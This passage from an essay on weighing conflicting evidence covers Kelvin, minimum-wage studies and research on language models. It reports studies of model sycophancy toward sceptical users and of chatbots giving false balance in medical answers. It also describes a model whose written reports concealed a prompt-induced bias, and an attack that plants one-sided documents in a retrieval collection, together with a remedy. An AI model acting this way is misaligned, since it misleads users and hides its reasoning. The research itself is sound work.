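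A theory's false assumption can also mislead researchers in other fields. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that Earth had taken between 20 million and 400 million years to cool from a molten state, and he later favoured the low end. Geologists who studied rock layers and erosion had thought Earth was much older, but they had no calculation as precise as his, and many shortened their estimates to fit. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had assumed that heat moved through a solid interior by conduction alone. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that an interior that carried heat more easily would allow an age of billions of years.

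A theory should override a measurement only when its assumptions have survived better tests than the measurement has, and when it contradicts the measurement rather than just failing to explain it. Relativity met both conditions when physicists doubted the faster-than-light neutrino. Kelvin's calculation failed the first because nobody had tested his assumptions about Earth's interior.

### The minimum wage

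Economists' long dispute over minimum wages is a case where theory and data each led to corrections in the other. In the standard competitive model, many employers compete for workers and each has to pay the going wage. A firm hires until one more worker would bring in less than that wage. If a law raises pay above the going wage, some workers would bring in less than they must be paid, so employment falls. By the early 1980s American studies seemed to support this prediction, typically estimating that a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1% to 3%.

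In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change.

| Full-time equivalent workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
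| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2.8 |

The Pennsylvania restaurants served as an estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the law. If that estimate is right, the higher minimum wage added 2.8 workers per restaurant, with a standard error of 1.4. Most of that figure comes from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania, so it depends heavily on whether Pennsylvania was a fair comparison.

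Many economists did not believe Card and Krueger's result. James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate, wrote in 1996 that no self-respecting economist would claim that minimum wages increase employment, just as no physicist would claim that water runs uphill. Earlier estimates implied that the law would cause a loss of about 0.8 workers per restaurant. Assuming chance was the only source of error, the result was about four times as likely if the law had no effect as if it caused that loss. By a rough calculation, a skeptic who was 90% sure of the loss, and considered no effect the only alternative, should have been about 70% sure after seeing the study.

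Critics questioned how employment had been measured. David Neumark and William Wascher (2000) used payroll records, some collected by an industry-backed group, and found that employment in New Jersey fell by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. They pointed out that the telephone survey had asked managers how many full-time and part-time staff they had, not how many hours those staff worked, and that the answers varied far more than the payroll records did. Card and Krueger (2000) replied with government payroll data and concluded that the law probably had no effect on fast-food employment in the state.

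The results also led economists to revisit an older theory. In the 1930s Joan Robinson had described monopsony, in which an employer has enough power over the local labour market to set wages. Such an employer has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so it hires fewer people than competing firms would. A minimum wage removes that reason to hire fewer people, because the employer already has to pay everyone the minimum.

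In an invented town, *L* people will work in restaurants if the hourly wage is 5 + 0.5*L* dollars, and the last of *L* workers brings in 20 − 0.5*L* dollars an hour. A single employer with 10 workers at $10 would have to pay all 11 workers $10.50 to hire one more. Its hourly wage bill would rise by $15.50, but the new worker would bring in only $14.50, so the employer stops at 10.

| Minimum wage | Workers hired by one dominant employer | Workers hired by competing employers |
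|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (at $10) | 15 (at $12.50) |
| $11 | 12 | 15 |
| $12.50 | 15 | 15 |
| $14 | 12 | 12 |
| $16 | 8 | 8 |

A moderate minimum raises employment under the dominant employer, and a high one lowers it under either.

This theory fits the employment results in New Jersey but not the price results. If restaurants hire more workers, they should make more meals and prices should fall, but Card and Krueger found that prices rose in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. The theory is also so flexible that it allows job gains, job losses or no change. A better test is its prediction that minimum wages do less harm to employment where few employers compete for workers. José Azar, Emiliano Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2019) found that pattern in American data, and employment rose in the most concentrated labour markets.

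*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 state-level minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. Over five years, the number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell and the number paying the minimum or slightly more rose, by 1.8% and 2.1% of total employment respectively. Employment among affected workers rose by 2.8%, plus or minus nearly 6 percentage points.

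Theory shaped how Cengiz and colleagues read the data. Both economic models imply that a minimum wage mainly affects jobs paying near the minimum. They showed that a common statistical method found large job losses mostly because well-paid jobs had disappeared in some states in the 1980s and early 1990s. A minimum wage could hardly have caused that, so they treated it as a sign of confounding. A reader who dismissed theory as the weakest kind of evidence would have less reason to doubt the estimate.

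The dispute over how minimum wages affect employment continues. David Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) collected American studies and found that 79% of the preferred estimates were negative, and that the evidence of job losses was stronger for teenagers and less educated workers. Economists have mostly moved from asking whether minimum wages must reduce employment to asking how high they can go before they do, and for which workers.

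### Text against numbers

Experiments have not tested language models on a conflict as complex as this exchange. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on a much simpler one. Four were Qwen3 models from 2025 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other three were Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion. All are far smaller than today's leading models.

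In the basic version, the prompt contains 16 readings of a risk level between 0 and 1, taken a minute apart, and a description in words of how the risk changed. One source suggests that the risk will be high in the next minute, and the other suggests that it will be low. The model must answer "high" or "low" without writing out any reasoning. A program generates both sources, so the researchers know which one is right.

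| Type of conflict | Source that is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same period, no further clue | Numbers in half the cases, text in half | Qwen3 favoured numbers, Llama and Mistral relied more on text, and Gemma was the most balanced |
| Different periods | The more recent source | Most models followed the more recent source |
| One source damaged | The undamaged source | Models followed it less consistently than they followed recency |
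| Outside forecast against numbers or text | The numbers or text | Qwen3 and Gemma often followed the forecast, and Llama and Mistral did so much less |

Models also tended to favour whichever source came last in the prompt. Llama and Mistral were somewhat less accurate when given numbers alone, so they may have favoured text partly because they had trouble with the numbers.

Carletti and colleagues describe these patterns as crude rules of thumb. That seems too harsh for the first row, because nothing in the prompt shows which source is right, so any fixed preference would be right half the time. Qwen3's preference also has some justification, since a series of readings contains more detail than a description without figures.

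The damaged-source test has a similar problem. To mark numbers as unreliable, the researchers deleted half of them at random. In one example, four of eight readings are missing and the other four are all below 0.4, but the correct answer is "high" because the intact description indicates it. Missing readings make a series less precise but don't turn high values into low ones, so a careful person might well have trusted the four that remained. The case for discounting a description is clearer when it is labeled as coming from partly corrupted data.

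Forecasts are the nearest thing in this experiment to a theoretical finding. In the prompt, a forecasting tool analyses the same observations, so it adds a prediction but no new data. Readings usually change by less than 0.1 a minute, so a forecast that contradicts a steady run of them should look doubtful. Qwen3 and Gemma nevertheless scored close to zero in some of these tests when the forecast came last. A model that behaved this way with real research might accept Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age over the evidence from rock layers. However, the models may just have picked the one number that directly answered the question.

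The descriptions summarize a series of numbers, though, so they are not qualitative research. Interviews contain information that the numbers lack, such as why women did not take a pill. A model's preference for readings over descriptions therefore doesn't show how it would treat interviews.

That preference may not extend to other kinds of summary. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models learned the results of a series of tosses from either a full record or a summary. On one question, three models gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight that 104 to 205 tosses deserve, while Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B gave a full record of 64 tosses the weight that only 23 and 42 deserve, respectively. On a question about the next toss, some models gave more weight to the full record and others to the summary.

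### How well models read interviews and field reports

Qualitative synthesis combines findings from several qualitative studies. Some methods mostly collect and sort what the studies reported, and others develop new interpretations from them. In *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds with language models in software engineering and compared the results with syntheses done by people.

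In the first trial, GPT-4o looked for themes in two position papers. When the researchers asked it to explain its stance, it appeared to default to positivism, the view that researchers can objectively measure a single reality. This is weak evidence of a built-in preference, because the researchers had asked for a realist synthesis, and they say realist approaches tend to go with positivism. They also found the model's descriptions of its own position superficial and often clichéd.

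The second trial, with GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more informative. Both models summarized 12 studies very well and sorted them into descriptive categories with few problems. They did worse when asked which limitations each study had found. At first they included points that a paper only mentioned, often from earlier work, which could lead a reviewer to count one finding several times. After the researchers asked for results only, most of the categories the models assigned were right, but the models missed so many others that overall agreement with the human synthesis was barely better than chance.

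In a larger test, *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label features such as dancing, fasting or emotional arousal in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Anthropologists had written most of the descriptions from fieldwork. The models ranged in size from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano from 2025.

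The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that were correct with the share of the features present that it found. A perfect score is 1. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on movements such as dancing, which the texts usually state outright. Scores fell below 0.30 on features a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

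A single expert labelled nearly all of these features, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with that person. Two experts labelled each text for six other features, all about people moving or making sounds together. They agreed almost perfectly on singing but poorly on general movement, and the models usually did better where the experts agreed more. The experts missed features about half the time but seldom reported one that was absent. If a feature is present in 16% of rituals, as in the larger set, those error rates correspond to an F1 of about 0.57, compared with the best model's 0.54 on the six features. The comparison is rough, because the true share may differ, but it suggests that the models were closer to individual experts here than the 0.41 implies.

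Results were also better in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes and worries. The models picked each person's three most important values from a list of ten that included security and achievement. Six experts had done the same, with only modest agreement. Qwen3-30B matched the experts' combined choices with an F1 of 57%, compared with 30% for random guessing. This was close to how well individual experts matched their colleagues. The models were worse at ranking the three values, and all of them chose security more often than the experts did.

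Kostina and colleagues describe two of the models as overconfident because the models' answers varied less between prompts than the experts' answers varied between people. But the six experts came to their interviews with different backgrounds, so their answers should vary more than one model's answers to several wordings of the same question.

### Does AI undervalue interpretive research?

Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, argue that AI for science has a quantitative bias. Developers have built specialized tools for images, statistics and large datasets, and systems that automate whole research projects don't include qualitative methods. Researchers who work with interviews mostly have to use general chatbots, which are hard to inspect, change without notice and may expose private data. Beltoft and Galke worry that this imbalance makes interpretive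 research seem less scientific. They call for tools that run on researchers' own computers, record how they reached an interpretation and preserve contradictions between accounts.

Beltoft and Galke present evidence about tools and investment but do not measure how models behave. They also list several systems for qualitative work, including Cody, which suggests labels for interview passages, and AI features in the established programs MAXQDA and NVivo, so the imbalance is one of degree. The results on field reports fit their view that general chatbots handle interpretive work poorly. But they blame the design of the tools, and a purpose-built tool could not remove all of the difficulty, because Goodall and colleagues found that some of it comes from texts whose interpretation experts also disagree on.

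Misreading qualitative findings is also a different fault from giving them too little weight. Suppose pupils in the late-start interviews said they did less homework, but a model reports that they did more and bases its conclusion on that. It has misread the interviews but given them plenty of weight. Another model might correctly report that the pupils did less homework, then conclude from the trial alone that later starts make no difference to learning. Reading the interviews more accurately would not fix the second model's mistake. Goodall and Kostina tested only reading, and Pizard and colleagues left out the step of weighting studies by quality.

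Few studies directly test the second fault. The closest seems to be *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025), in which GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, scored sociology articles from one to four stars based on their titles and abstracts. The articles came from pairs of rival approaches, such as positivism and interpretivism. Interpretivism treats knowledge as dependent on people's viewpoints and the meanings they give to events.

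With a neutral prompt, the model gave similar average scores to both sides of most pairs. This is evidence against a strong built-in preference, but the first of the two studies could easily have missed a moderate one. When Thelwall checked a sample of its articles, only 66% belonged to the approach they were supposed to represent, and 23.5% belonged to the rival approach. That much mixing would shrink a real gap in scores to less than half its size. There were also no expert scores for the same articles, so equal scores were not necessarily fair.

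The prompt mattered more. In the second study, which used 3,940 better-matched articles, the model scored interpretivist articles substantially lower when the prompt told it to believe that science can objectively measure social facts. This was the largest effect of any pairing of prompt and article approach. The model's written reports never seemed to give the approach as the reason for a low score, so a user who read them would not have noticed the effect. An instruction to rely on "objective" or "rigorous" evidence might have a similar effect in a synthesis, though nobody appears to have tested this.

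*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) found that ChatGPT scored the health and natural sciences higher than experts did, and suggested as one possible reason that it may favor the definiteness of quantitative research. But when Thelwall compared health and life science articles within the same journal, the words "qualitative", "interviews" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B in one of the 15 journals, while "questionnaire" was associated with lower scores in two. This model may score surveys lower than interviews.

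Including theory seems to raise the score a model gives a paper. Kousha and Thelwall cite work on library and information science in which models gave higher scores to papers with more theory, statistics and experiments. However, the papers with more theory may have been better, and a paper can cite a theory without deriving a result from it.

Human judgements are not a neutral standard for assessing how models treat these findings. Thelwall describes an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from the UK's national research assessment, in which experts seemed to give qualitative research lower scores. A model that matched those experts perfectly would also score qualitative research lower, but its agreement with them would not show whether they were right.

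## False balance and overstated consensus

A model can read every finding correctly and weigh the findings sensibly but still mislead a user in how it presents the result. It creates false balance if it describes two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one, and it overstates consensus if it describes a question as settled when the evidence is weak or the relevant fields disagree.

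False balance and overstated consensus both give a position space and confidence that don't match the evidence for it. Suppose the evidence justifies 97% confidence in a claim, but a model writes that experts are divided, which many readers would take to mean about 50%. Under the Brier score, that adds (0.97 − 0.5)², or 0.22, to the expected penalty. If the evidence justifies only 60% confidence and the model writes as if it were 97%, that adds 0.14. A model that hedges more on every question will overstate consensus less often but create false balance more often.

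The space an answer gives each view is a less reliable guide to whether it reflects the evidence fairly than the confidence it expresses in each. A user who asks what climate sceptics believe should get an answer mostly about those beliefs, and correcting a myth takes more words than stating a fact. Space misleads readers when they take it as a sign of how strong the evidence is, as they may with a list of options or a pair of quotations.

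The term false balance comes from studies of journalism. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the human contribution. Reporters had followed a professional norm of quoting both sides, which is a sensible precaution for a reporter who can't judge the science.

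*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, describes false balance in reporting on the MMR vaccine and autism. It identifies the same problem in coverage from September 2025, when President Trump warned pregnant women that paracetamol could cause autism and some outlets treated his warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

A rebuttal can also be overstated. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (Ahlqvist et al., 2024) studied nearly 2.5 million Swedish children. Autism was about 5% more common among children exposed to acetaminophen in the womb, but the difference disappeared in comparisons between siblings. It is fair to conclude from this that acetaminophen probably does not cause autism, but false to say that no study has found a link.

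### Settled questions, open questions and rival fields

The rule is easiest to apply when a question is settled and only a fringe disagrees, as with whether humans are causing global warming. John Cook and colleagues (2013) classified 11,944 abstracts in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Of those that took a position on the cause, 97% attributed the warming to human activity. Counting papers is a reasonable shortcut here because the fields that agree, from atmospheric physics to the study of ice cores, use different methods and are unlikely to share the same mistake. A model should state the conclusion plainly and mention the denial only if it helps the user.

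When a question is open within one field, an even-handed answer can be accurate. Epidemiologists still disagree about whether hormone therapy protects the hearts of women who start it soon after menopause, so a model that reported only the protective results would overstate the consensus. But the favored answer to an open question can be anywhere from 50% to perhaps 85% likely to be right, and a model that calls every unsettled question a toss-up creates a milder form of false balance.

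The rule is hardest to apply when two fields have each reached a consensus and the two contradict each other. In 1967 Vincent Sarich and Allan Wilson compared a blood protein in humans and apes and estimated that the two lineages had split about 5 million years ago. Most palaeontologists put the split at 15 million years ago or more, largely because they classed *Ramapithecus*, a fossil ape about 14 million years old, as an early human relative. Other molecular comparisons also pointed to a recent split. Around 1980, better fossils showed that *Ramapithecus* belonged with the relatives of the orangutan, and most palaeontologists accepted a more recent split.

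Counting experts in 1970 would have favoured the wrong answer. The reasons are general:

- The size of a field depends on funding and student numbers as well as on the strength of its evidence.
- Members of a field share its assumptions and often its data. The palaeontologists relied on the same few jaw fragments.
- People who reject a field's assumptions tend not to join it. Nearly all homeopaths think homeopathy works, which is no evidence that it does.

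Suppose a survey reaches 900 members of one field, of whom 95% say yes, and 100 members of another, of whom 95% say no. Overall, 86% of the experts say yes, which sounds like a consensus with a few dissenters and hides that nearly everyone in the second field disagrees. If errors within each field have a correlation of 0.5, each group provides only about as much evidence as two independent opinions, so the first group's being nine times larger adds almost no evidence.

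Giving each field half the space doesn't solve the problem, because it counts fields instead of people. Equal space would be false balance if one field's main assumption had survived good tests and the other's had not. In 1970 the dispute depended on whether *Ramapithecus* was a human relative and whether proteins change at a steady rate. An answer that named those two assumptions would have been more useful than either field's date or an average of the two.

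### The BMJ Open audit

In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) checked chatbot answers for false balance and other faults. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per topic rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

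According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user towards an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional advice. The raters scored accuracy and completeness, and paid particular attention to whether an answer balanced scientific and non-scientific claims regardless of the evidence. An answer could also be rated poorly for a factual error or an omission, so the 49.6% of answers rated problematic is not a rate of false balance.

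Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice* reports that chatbots asked for options better than chemotherapy often gave a short warning and then listed unproven treatments such as acupuncture, herbal medicine and cancer diets. Surgery or immunotherapy does work better than chemotherapy for some cancers. Listing herbs as an option implies that they belong in the same class as those treatments, even after a warning.

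Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. Results also differed by topic. The z-scores below compare each topic's results with those expected by chance if topic made no difference, and a positive score means worse than expected.

| Topic | Mean z-score |
|---|---|
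| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

The chatbots may have done better on vaccines and cancer because health agencies have published so many corrections of myths about them. But each topic had its own ten questions and pair of raters, so harder questions or stricter experts could explain part of the difference. Some questions were also less settled than others. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) includes examples such as whether 5G causes cancer, which has a clear answer, and whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, which is a prediction.

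Reports of the audit often singled out Grok. BMJ Group reported that 29 of its 50 answers were highly problematic, but the z-score of 2.07 in the abstract corresponds to about 15 such answers. The 29 probably includes answers rated somewhat problematic. With five chatbots and three ratings, there are 15 such comparisons, so one z-score that high (p = 0.038) could easily be due to chance. The chatbots also did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.566).

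Tiller and colleagues also found in their audit that the answers were consistently confident, and BMJ Group mentions "few caveats or disclaimers". Yet Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, reports that 72% of all answers, and between 28 and 44 of each chatbot's 50, included a caveat or a recommendation to see a professional. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "ask your doctor" doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. The models' tendency to avoid answering "uncertain effect" in MedEvidence points to the same weakness.

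The 49.6% is not an estimate of how often people get bad health answers today. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The models they tested are also old. Hedrih lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022 and was already outdated when the researchers tested it.

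### When a user voices doubt

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear, might also lead a model into false balance when a user is sceptical. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) looked for sycophancy in three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Cheon reports a total of 135,000 answers, but the breakdown in the paper multiplies out to 202,500.

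The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. In some, the user asked about an established fact, such as the main cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user stated a common myth as their own belief. Cheon kept the question the same but varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

An automated judge scored the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, and nearly all scored close to zero. To detect smaller changes, Cheon separately counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides. On climate, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by only 0.002. Llama's hedging and two-sided phrases did not increase significantly, and expressions of concern made almost no difference to any of the models.

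An answer can use more consensus phrases without taking a firmer position, so Cheon had another judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge picked the answer to the sceptical user as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs; chance would give 50%.

The pattern did not hold on every topic. Strong scepticism raised Llama's rate of consensus phrases by 0.133 when it corrected climate myths, but lowered the rate by 0.050 when it corrected vaccine myths. Qwen's answers on vaccines changed about as much as its answers on climate. Cheon regards Llama's weaker vaccine rebuttals as the most consequential result, since vaccine myths can lead directly to harm. However, Cheon reports no paired comparison for vaccines, so the evidence for this result is weaker than for the climate result. A rebuttal with fewer phrases like "scientists agree" might also explain the facts just as well.

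A second experiment continued each climate conversation for five turns, as the user grew more sceptical and ended up voicing conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it fell by 0.38 for statements of fact and rose by 0.50 for corrections of myths. Qwen's average fell by 0.22 and Mistral's rose by 0.17. Cheon used few questions here and does not present the sizes of these changes as precise.

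A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so it shouldn't change a model's stated confidence, although it may be helpful to mention the consensus more often to someone who questions it. By that standard, Mistral's steady answers look best, but Cheon calls them accidental. Probes trained on the models' internal numbers could distinguish sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time in Mistral, which suggested that Mistral hardly registered the doubt. That conclusion may be too strong, because the confidence intervals imply that Cheon scored each probe on only 50 examples, and Mistral did react after several turns, so it must have registered something.

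Llama's reaction to climate scepticism could lead to overstated consensus on questions that are less settled. If a user's doubt always makes a model's answers more emphatic, it will do so even when the doubt is justified. Cheon tested only settled science, where asserting the consensus is always correct, so the experiment could not have detected this.

### Comparing the two studies

Tiller and colleagues found many bad answers, some with false balance, while Cheon found no shift towards false balance in single answers. The studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

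| | Tiller and colleagues | Cheon |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five consumer chatbots, released 2022–2024 | Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Topics | Cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition, athletic performance | Climate change, vaccines, evolution |
| Prompts | Open and closed questions written to invite bad advice | Established facts and familiar myths, with more or less doubt |
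| Measure | Experts' rating of each answer | Mainly the change in wording as doubt increased |
| Main result | 49.6% problematic | No shift towards false balance in a single turn |

The audit measured how good the answers were, whereas Cheon mostly measured whether doubt changed them. A chatbot that always listed acupuncture beside chemotherapy would do badly in the audit but show no change in Cheon's test.

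The type of question also matters. Cheon's prompts concerned a specific claim that the model could affirm or correct, so they were more like the audit's closed questions, on which the chatbots did much better. The only topic in both studies was vaccines, which was the chatbots' best topic. Neither study included a question on which two fields disagree.

### Supplying both sides

False balance comes from giving a weak position too much space. The opposite danger is that a search system gives a model documents from only one side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for this. For 210 questions on 42 contested public issues, they added documents to the search collection that all argued for one side. The documents made accurate claims, so fact-checking would not have removed them.

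A separate model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. An average near zero means that the answers as a whole leaned neither way. At the highest dose, the added documents made up 18.9% of the documents arguing about a typical topic. Claude Opus 4.8's answers averaged +0.373 when the added documents were all supportive and −0.325 when they were all opposed. The added documents made up a larger share of what the model read, averaging 1.7 of the five documents in the supportive case and 1.4 in the opposed case.

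The remedy uses a small classifier to label the retrieved documents and select two that support the proposition, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. It also adds a prompt instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Average with added supportive documents | Average with added opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
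| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced five, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone removed about a third of the lean in one direction and a tenth in the other. It could not supply arguments missing from the documents. Selecting balanced documents accounted for most of the reduction, and combining the two brought the averages close to zero. Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also leaned towards the added documents, and the combination moved their averages back towards zero. However, the lean of Google's Gemma in the opposing case was so small that its improvement could be chance.

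The remedy also seemed harmless when nobody had tampered with the collection. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the remedy and 4.0 without it, and its accuracy ratings hardly changed. But GPT-5.4 judged accuracy only against the documents supplied, so an answer that presented a weak position as strong would still have scored high if the documents did the same.

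### When balancing creates false balance

Zero is a sensible target for a large set of policy questions that depend partly on values, but it would be wrong for settled scientific questions, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

Suppose a search for the cause of recent warming returns 50 documents, of which 48 attribute it to human activity and two deny this. The balancing rule checks the top 20 for two opposing documents and, if it finds fewer, continues to rank 50, so it will find both denials even if they rank 49th and 50th. With no neutral document available, the model would read three documents that attribute warming to human activity and two that deny this. The denials would make up 40% of what the model reads, compared with 4% of the search results.

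When a model is shown equal numbers of studies from each side, careful weighing can't recover the evidence left out. If eight of ten independent studies support a hypothesis and two oppose it, with a Bayes factor of 3 for each supporting study and 1/3 for each opposing one, the full set moves even prior odds to 3⁶, or 729 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8%. A model given only two studies from each side would stay at 50%, even if it weighed all four perfectly.

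The wording of the instruction also matters. Weighing evidence even-handedly can mean applying the same standards to both sides, which is always right, or giving both sides the same weight, which is right only if their evidence is about equally strong. Yang and colleagues included a safeguard: "if the question is genuinely contested, your answer should reflect that balance". But they begin the prompt by telling the model that the question is contested and that it must use only the documents provided. If the question is actually settled, the model has still been told otherwise and is not allowed to use what it learned in training to object. Some developers have rules about which topics count as contested, but anyone using a prompt like this one would make that decision for the model.

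Another line of the instruction is that a single long or emphatic document should not determine the conclusion. This is good advice for weighing essays, but applied to research it could lead a model to discount the full report of a large trial because three short commentaries disagree with it.

Balancing would help more when two fields have opposite consensuses and one publishes far more than the other. A search in 1970 for the date of the human–ape split might have returned five papers on fossils and none on proteins. Reserving places for the minority view would have given the model both lines of evidence. The classifier would have to recognize each paper's position, though, and it sometimes failed to do this even with policy essays. It labelled two documents as opposed to voting machines because they attacked online voting, although both defended the machines.

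Even some of the policy questions have evidence that favours one side. Yang and colleagues list a question about over-the-counter birth control as a failure because Claude's answer stayed supportive despite the remedy, though they say that one supportive answer is not a problem in itself. The US drug regulator approved an over-the-counter birth control pill in 2023, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists supports such sales, so the supportive answer may have been the better one. Running Cheon's climate and vaccine questions through the same system would show how often balancing turns a correct answer into an evasive one.

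## What a trustworthy synthesis should do

A model told to weigh both sides evenly, or to trust the randomized trial, follows a rule about evidence. A model with no such instruction follows habits it acquired in training. Users rarely find out which rule produced their answer, and developers may not know either.

### Loi's epistemic constitution

Loi, whose experiment with political sources was described earlier, wants developers to write these rules in an "epistemic constitution". It would state how a model should weigh evidence, when a source should matter and how much confidence to express. The idea extends Anthropic's practice of training Claude on written principles.

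Loi mainly argues that models already apply such rules inconsistently. At the end of one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. At the end of another, after its ratings of one text had varied by 0.40 depending on the named source, it wrote that considering the source is important. Each principle is right in some situations, but the model didn't explain how to tell which one applied. Loi suspects that models learn this inconsistency from human raters, who are inconsistent too, though outputs alone can't confirm that.

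Loi compares two ways to write a constitution. In what Loi calls the Platonic approach, designers decide in advance what correct reasoning is, and the model judges arguments on logic and evidence alone. In the Liberal approach, nobody has a privileged view of correct reasoning. The constitution sets procedures, and the model may give weight to a source if it explains why and treats every side the same way. Loi, adapting a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, considers a procedure acceptable if nobody who wants shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it.

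Loi prefers the Liberal approach because few claims are as easy to check as a proof. When a model can check only part of a claim, it should judge that part without regard to the source and state which part it checked. This applies to most research papers, because a reader can check whether a design suits the question but has to trust that the researchers followed it.

Several of Loi's norms apply directly to conflicting evidence:

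- Calibration: the model neither overstates its certainty nor hedges more than the evidence warrants.
- Provenance: it distinguishes what it read in a document from what it remembers or infers.
- Fair representation: people on each side could recognize their own position in the answer.
- Stability: rewording the same evidence does not change the verdict.
- Separate judgements: the quality of an argument, the credibility of its source and the chance that the source really made it are three different questions.
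- Credit for costly statements: a claim that costs the speaker something can deserve extra weight.

The last norm follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a drug company's researchers would report a benefit with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it does not. Their report of a benefit has a Bayes factor of 1.5. A report of no benefit has a factor of 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, so it should shift a reader's log odds more than three times as far.

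This example also answers one of Loi's arguments against the Platonic approach. Loi accepts that a sophisticated Platonic constitution could include rules about sources, but thinks nobody could list in advance what every kind of speaker stands to lose by making every kind of statement. Bayes' rule can be applied without such a list, but someone has to estimate the probabilities in each case. That takes the kind of judgement Loi wants to protect, so a workable constitution would probably combine a formal rule with case-by-case estimates.

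Loi anticipates two other problems. People may admit a weakness as a sales technique, so the credit they get should depend on whether the admission really hurts their case. And a model's idea of what a group would normally argue may be a stereotype, so the model should base it on documented positions. This applies to disciplines too, since "economists oppose regulation" is a poor guide to what any particular economist thinks.

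The Scanlon test is less useful when two fields disagree about evidence. An economist could reasonably reject a rule that gives full credit to cohort studies with unmeasured confounding, and an epidemiologist could reasonably reject one that ignores those studies. Both might accept a rule that the model must state how likely confounding is, but that rule doesn't determine the probability it should give. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different conclusions. Loi also says a constitution should cover how to weigh different types of evidence, but develops only the part about sources.

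### What developers and the US government ask for

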